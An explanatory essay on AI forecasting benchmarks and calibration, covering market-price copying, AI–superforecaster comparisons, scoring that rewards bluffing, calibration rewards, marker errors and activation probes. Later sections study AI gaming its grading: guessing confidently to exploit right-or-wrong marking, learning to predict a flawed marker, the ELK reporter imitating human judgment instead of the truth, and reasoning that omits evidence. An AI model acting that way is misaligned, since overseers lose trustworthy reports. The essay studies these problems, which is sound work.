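System 1 came last even though it was the best at separating events that happened from events that didn't. It would come first if every system were perfectly calibrated. This would be useful for its developers to know, since recalibrating a system is usually easier than giving it new information.

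The differences are less certain than Merkle and Hartman's intervals suggest, because the intervals reflect only how much the results vary with the labels. A different set of 76 questions could change the results much more. The method also requires every forecaster to answer the same questions, so it can't compare ForecastBench's superforecasters with current AI systems.

### Half the weight on 57 questions

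ForecastBench gives its market and dataset halves equal weight. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market items and 521 dataset items, so each market item counts about nine times as much as each dataset item.

Unequal weights make an average noisier. If the scores are independent and equally variable, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1 / (1/(4 × 57) + 1/(4 × 521)) ≈ 205

The superforecasters' overall score covers 578 items but is therefore about as noisy as a plain average of 205. About 90% of its variance comes from the 57 market questions.

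Even an effective sample size of 205 is probably too high. The superforecasters' round had only 200 questions, of which 90 were market questions, so the 521 dataset items must come from at most 110 questions scored on several dates. Whether a share price has risen after six months is closely related to whether it has risen after a year. If each dataset question had the same answer on every date, the effective sample size would be about 150.

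Forecasters' scores also cover different time horizons. A new system joins the tournament leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts from that round have come due, while the superforecasters' scores include forecasts made a year ahead. The difficulty adjustment has to correct for this difference as well as for the difference in topics.

### Copying the market price

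Many entrants do little more than repeat the market's forecast. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The table compares scores on market questions in August 2026. It uses the Brier Index, on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

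| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the top AI system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models would have done better by repeating the number in their prompts. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that only repeated that number would have.

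ForecastBench takes the average difference between a forecaster's score and the market's, adds the market's average score over all resolved questions (0.0769), and converts the total into an index. Across 3,175 questions, the displayed price, which the copier submits, scored 0.0076 worse than the price on the due date. The copier's total is therefore 0.0845, which gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.9.

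Dominus found that none of the 527 entries significantly beat the market price and that 442 did significantly worse. The test used the price from the due date, which was newer and harder to beat than the one entrants saw. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw, and the superforecasters and Cassi probably beat it by more than the analysis suggests.

The same calculation explains a change in the superforecasters' index. Good Judgment quoted it as 80.3 in April 2026, but by August it was 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the market was still 0.0173. Harder questions had resolved, which raised the market's average Brier score from about 0.056 to 0.077. Putting those averages into the formula gives 80.3 and 75.6. Everyone's index falls when the average rises, so the drop doesn't show who is better, and comparing a new system's August score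 with the superforecasters' April score would be very misleading.

Half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Forecasters can gain little on these questions, since correcting a price of 3% to a true chance of 1% improves the expected score by only 0.0004. The published summary figures don't allow a direct check of the share of such questions, but the average market score of 0.077 is consistent with it, since a calibrated price of 92% has an expected score of 0.074.

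A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. One anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time, but when the price is 1%, any sensible forecast will be close to it.

### What does this teach a developer to build?

A developer starting with a plain language model should first make sure it uses the market price, which adds about 16 index points. Looking up the latest price instead of using the displayed one could add another 1.3 points to the score of a model that copies the price. Working on the research and judgment that put the best system about 4 points above the latest price makes sense only after these two steps.

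The market price is good evidence, so a forecaster with nothing to add should report something close to it, and doing so is honest. But a company asking whether its supplier will go bankrupt usually has no price to look up. The institute's models scored only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% when they had no price, though they also had no search tools. A high score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would forecast without a market.

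Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, tried to measure how much information forecasters add to the market price. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and recorded how much the log score improved. The improvement was about 0.001 per question for AI models between 2024 and 2026, with no upward trend, and about 0.09 for superforecasters. The human figure comes from one round with 23 forecasters, and most of the models had simple prompts and little or no ability to do research. Systems with research tools did slightly better, though the evidence is weak.

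This measure wouldn't work well as a target for developers. When Vaticinus Research split each round's questions at random into two halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The measure also doesn't reflect calibration, because the calculation corrects any consistent overconfidence before measuring the improvement.

A simpler change would give more weight to questions priced between, say, 20% and 80% when the round opens. Honest reporting would remain optimal, because the organiser would fix the weights before anyone forecast. Research would matter more to the score, although copying would still be a good starting point. Dominus suggests leaving the scores unchanged and marking the copier's score on the leaderboard, which would at least show readers how much each system adds.

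### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute argued that leading AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. It tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. By convention, a p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with equal accuracy. The institute said the results fitted parity better than AI superiority, and warned that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

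High p-values are weak evidence of equality when the sample is this small. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted Brier score beat the superforecasters' by 0.005, but the intervals Dominus gives for the two scores imply a 95% interval for Cassi's lead of roughly −0.02 to 0.03. The superforecasters could still be ahead by as much as their overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, when the institute reported that they outperformed every model by a modest gap.

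Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the AI systems were racing against people who had "left the track two years ago". This objection is partly mistaken because the adjustment compares the superforecasters with market prices from 2024, not with anything known in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since then, beating them by the same margin is now harder, which would make the AI result more impressive. The age of the forecasts is a bigger problem for dataset questions. As Good Judgment had pointed out in April, the templates were new to the superforecasters, while developers have had two years to prepare for them.

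Good Judgment also objects to what the benchmark measures. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, don't call for geopolitical judgment. And nobody has shown how much the leading systems rely on market prices. This last objection also applies to the superforecasters. They saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

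The comparison is also unfair to AI in one respect. A reader commenting on the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market while superforecasters had beaten it. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score was only 0.006 better than a forecast of 92% would have earned, so a handful of such decisions is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

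Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions don't need the adjustment, and their recent results also suggest the two are approaching parity. In the Metaculus series that Wilson reports, the professionals' lead over a team of the best bots fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on August 20 and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

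By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treated it as settled that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Good Judgment continued to publish evidence of its forecasters' skill. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, with one still undecided. But this compares the superforecasters with a market, not with AI, and a national swing can affect all 16 races at once.

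People and current systems seem to forecast short-term public questions about equally well. This conclusion rests mainly on the Metaculus results and would be less certain from ForecastBench alone. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would let it compare people and current systems on the same questions. The round would answer Good Judgment's complaint that superforecasters had to work alone only if they could work in teams and also update their forecasts.

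## When does marking teach a model to bluff?

Forecasting leaderboards score a stated probability, but most tests of a language model's knowledge score only the answer. The answer is still a kind of forecast, because the model can't be certain it is right. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, if a test asks for the birthday of a little-known historian and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none.

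*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and which models to release, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that knows as much but admits uncertainty. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes such decisions.

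"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten benchmarks that feature on popular leaderboards. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still favour a passable answer containing a false claim over an admission of ignorance. The sample is small, and for some of the ten, such as a test of following instructions, it is unclear what an honest "I don't know" would look like. But the survey leaves little doubt that right-or-wrong marking is the norm.

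It is less clear how much this marking drives what developers do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in Nature, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Accuracy doesn't reflect that difference, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since early models, according to the paper, although right-or-wrong marking was common throughout. Other pressures, such as customer complaints, must matter too.

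### What should a wrong answer cost?

The usual remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct k points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects p − k(1 − p) points, and should answer only if

p > k/(1 + k)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

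Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. The published scores for SimpleQA imply the following shares of right and wrong answers, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
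|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removes 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 10/19 of a point, or about 0.53. The break-even penalty is about 0.4 for Grok 4, 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.2 for GPT-5. So even a mild penalty would reverse the decision for all four models, at least if the extra computing is cheap.

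### One strict benchmark among many lenient ones

Developers care about many benchmarks at once. Suppose a share λ of the questions charges k points for a wrong answer, the rest charge nothing, and the model can't tell which are which. Its expected score from answering is

(1 − λ)p + λ[p − k(1 − p)] = p − λk(1 − p)

so it should answer when p > λk/(1 + λk). Only the average penalty, λk, matters.

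| Penalty for a wrong answer | 10% of questions charge it | 50% charge it | All charge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 60% | 75% |
| 9 | 47% | 82% | 90% |

If one question in ten has a penalty of 3, the model should still give answers that are wrong three times out of four. Raising the confidence threshold for answering to 75% would take a penalty of 30 on those questions. λ is the penalized questions' share of the total weight, so if a leaderboard averages within each benchmark first, a short strict benchmark counts as much as a long lenient one.

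The strict benchmark can still have an effect when the threshold is low. A penalty of 3 on a tenth of the questions averages 0.3 per question. At that level, the consistency check would be worth running for GPT-5, would roughly break even for Claude Opus 4.5, and would not be worth running for the other two.

A model no longer has to compromise if each question states its penalty, an approach Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric". It can then guess on the lenient questions and abstain on the strict ones. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's average score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With the penalty stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, the models used the check to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

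But without the check, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Models evidently need a good estimate of how likely they are to be right, as well as the size of the penalty. People also rarely mention a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could learn to bluff only when no penalty is stated. To prevent this, some tests would have to penalize errors without stating the penalty, and the threshold on those questions would again depend on λ.

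Some newer benchmarks report errors separately, such as AA-Omniscience, whose "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future lists rates for models from spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also lists GPT-5.5 as getting 57% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 37% wrong. It would then average 0.20 points per question with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and −0.54 with a penalty of 3. These figures are second-hand, and the same table contains an impossible ratio of wrong to right answers, so they are only a rough guide. If they are about right, leading models still differed a great deal in how often they guessed.

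### Facts that appear only once

Marking can explain why models guess, but not why there is so much they don't know. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model at this stage will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none.

Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement about a birthday has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. The model can't know these birthdays, but if it imitates the text, it will give dates about as often as the text does, and nearly all its dates for unfamiliar people will be wrong. It should therefore get about 20% of birthdays or more wrong.

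The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are facts seen only once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. The third term shrinks slowly as N grows. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with a hundred million examples, but only about 8% with a million.

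It also rests on strong assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. There is only one way to write each fact, the text has no errors, and people ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, which seems right for mistakes in the text. A different question mix could increase or reduce errors, since people who ask mostly about celebrities will ask about few facts that appear only once in the text.

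The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Titles of books and papers usually appear many times in training data, yet models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store such facts. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between errors and facts seen once.

The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday avoids these errors, but its δ is large because it no longer imitates the text. Kalai and colleagues describe such a model as poorly calibrated, but it can still be calibrated in the usual sense, for instance if it gives its best guess a probability of 1 in 365 when asked for one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also stresses that models can abstain.

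### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

After this first stage, developers often train models with rewards, often giving just one point for a right answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, which left many answers uncertain.

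One version of the model earned a point for each right answer and stated its confidence only when the researchers tested it. The other also stated a confidence q during training, and its reward included a Brier term:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and on six tests that played no part in training.

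| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it elsewhere, probably because the model claimed near-certainty every time. A forecaster who always says 100% has a calibration error of 0.37 if it is right 63.0% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the untrained model's average confidence was about 93%. Training therefore made the model more confident everywhere, and its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because its accuracy rose more than its confidence.

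The reward never depended on the model's stated confidence, so this isn't quite evidence that the reward taught it to exaggerate. A score that is constant in the stated confidence is proper but not strictly proper, so the model received the same reward whether it reported its actual confidence or any other number.

RLCR's reward needs both its correctness term and its Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong with 0% confidence. With both terms, the reward is the same as OpenForecaster's score for open-ended questions. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then expects a score of p², so it should give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues point out that the log score can't replace the Brier term because it has no lower limit. With the log score, an answer with less than about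 a 65% chance of being right would score lower, on average, than a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence.

The RLCR reward, which simplifies to 2qy − q², is closely related to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a test asks every question many times, with a credit for abstaining that ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever the credit is below q. Its average score is then (1 + 2qy − q²)/2. This is half the RLCR reward plus a constant, so it rewards exactly the same behaviour. In effect, RLCR trains the model on tests with every level of abstention credit, from the most lenient to the strictest.

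OpenForecaster answered "Unknown" so often because questions that a model rarely gets right carried little weight. The same low weight seems to have done little harm on HotpotQA, where the trained model was right more than half the time.

Asking for more careful reasoning helped only a little by itself. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model's error was 0.26 even without that analysis. A second model, trained only to judge whether the first model's answers were right, reached 0.24, but the developer has to train and run two models.

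A model trained with RLCR is still quite overconfident on unfamiliar tests, with a large error of 0.21. When it gave several answers that couldn't all be true, its confidence in them could add up to more than 100%. Adding up the confidences is a useful check because it requires no answer key.

### Does calibration learned from forecasting carry over?

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that after OpenForecaster trained on forecasting questions, its calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA, the science test GPQA-Diamond and the broader MMLU-Pro. The model had no news articles to consult on these tests, though it often had some in training.

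This is encouraging, but a model that had only learned to lower all its probabilities would also look better calibrated on any test where it had been overconfident. The forecasting results don't rule out that explanation for the factual tests. Damani and colleagues offer better evidence that a model can learn more than general caution. On their six other tests, the chance that the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% without training to 68% with RLCR. Lowering every confidence by the same amount wouldn't have changed that chance.

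A developer can use calibrated confidence to decide when a model should abstain. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests replacing answers with "I do not know" when their probability is below 10%. The threshold formula gives 10% when a wrong answer does a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. A doctor checking a dose would want a much higher threshold.

### When the answer key is wrong

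All these rewards depend on someone or something marking the answers. A proper score therefore elicits the probability that the marker will accept an answer, which can differ from the probability that it is true. If the marker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the best report for an answer with a chance p of being right is

q* = pa + (1 − p)b

If the marker randomly rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the best report for a 99% belief is 94%. Such errors also limit how strict a penalty can be. A penalty of 19 sets the threshold for answering at 95%, but the marker accepts even a certainly correct answer only 95% of the time, so answering would never raise the expected score.

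Automatic marking of forecasting questions has errors of about this size. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and look up the outcomes a few months later. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. An expert then checked 100 questions and found four mistakes. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have had no outcome. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

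Even rare mistakes in resolving questions can distort what a model learns about unlikely events. About 70 of the 100 checked questions resolved no, so one false "yes" suggests an error rate of roughly 1.4%, though a single case is very weak evidence. At that rate, events with a true chance of 1% would resolve yes about 2.4% of the time, and a model trained on those results would learn the higher figure.

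Predictable mistakes are worse than random ones because a forecaster can exploit them. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. On their own, the agents would have cancelled no questions, but the expert judged that 3 of the 100 should have had no outcome. Voting helps only partly, since copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100.

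Suppose two forecasters have the same knowledge, and both give 90% to the outcome they expect. One predicts what will happen, and the other predicts how the question will be marked. On a question that is marked incorrectly, the first gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the second gets 0.01, where lower is better. If 2% of questions are marked incorrectly and the second forecaster foresees every case, its average score is better by 0.016, about the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) on these questions. No forecaster could foresee every mistake, so the real advantage would be smaller, and nobody has shown that current models exploit it.

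In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, one language model marked OpenForecaster's answers in training and, as a sensible precaution, a different one marked them in testing. If the forecaster had learned to exploit the first marker's mistakes, its scores should have risen less under the second, unless both markers made the same mistakes. The two markers agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found their judgments right at least 95% of the time.

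Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the general problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there, while the system might represent internally that the diamond is gone. The developers train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using the system's internal state, and mark its answers by what they see on camera.

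The reporter could learn to translate what the system represents, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would say. Both methods earn full marks when people judge correctly, but only the second does when the camera footage misleads them. Switching to another proper score doesn't help, because the answers used for marking are wrong in those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would produce the first kind of reporter even in the worst case, and didn't find one.

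When experts can find the truth with more effort, weighting the questions can partly fix the problem. Suppose experts correct the marks on a random 10% of questions, and the model can't tell which. On a question where the truth is "no" but the usual marker will say "yes", the model's best report is a 90% chance of yes if all questions count equally, 50% if corrected questions count nine times as much as the others, and 0% if only corrected questions count. The expert who checked the 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on each, so correcting a tenth of the full set would take about 32 hours. Weighting doesn't help in cases like the diamond, where the experts can't see the truth either.

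### Does a model represent more than it states?

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, a developer can try to estimate confidence from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained for forecasting. They fitted a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict whether the model's answer will be correct.

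On 302 test questions with ten answers each, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was right only 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%.

The paper's title overstates what this comparison shows. The researchers fitted the probe to outcomes but did not adjust the stated confidence, and the two were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A curve that turned the model's "93%" into 70% and its "75%" into 44% might have closed most of the gap without using the activations. In a separate mathematics test with another model, stated confidence corrected in this way was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an error of 0.125 against 0.143.

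The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model without special training for forecasting, are stronger evidence that the model has information it doesn't state. The probe gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. Correcting the scale of the stated confidence couldn't produce this advantage by itself. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the model's probability, but for the related GLM-4.7-Flash it was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

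Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning of Eternis-Forecaster 8B reflected the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from its instructions. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. When they added a false article, the model usually used it as evidence and mentioned it in its reasoning. It used the false article without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions.

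The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. The reasoning often leaves out evidence that affected the forecast, but the experiment doesn't show that the model intended to hide it. Comparing texts by their shared words and characters can also miss a change in the argument. The model may also settle on much of its forecast before it writes any reasoning. When the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster skip the reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with nearly the same confidence.

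Using a probe also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Sarfati and colleagues fitted theirs to answers marked by a language model, so it too estimates whether the marker will accept an answer. To test this, experts could recheck a few hundred questions on which the marker is likely to err. If the probe's estimates agreed with the marker's verdicts more often than with the experts', the probe would have learned to predict the marker's verdicts.
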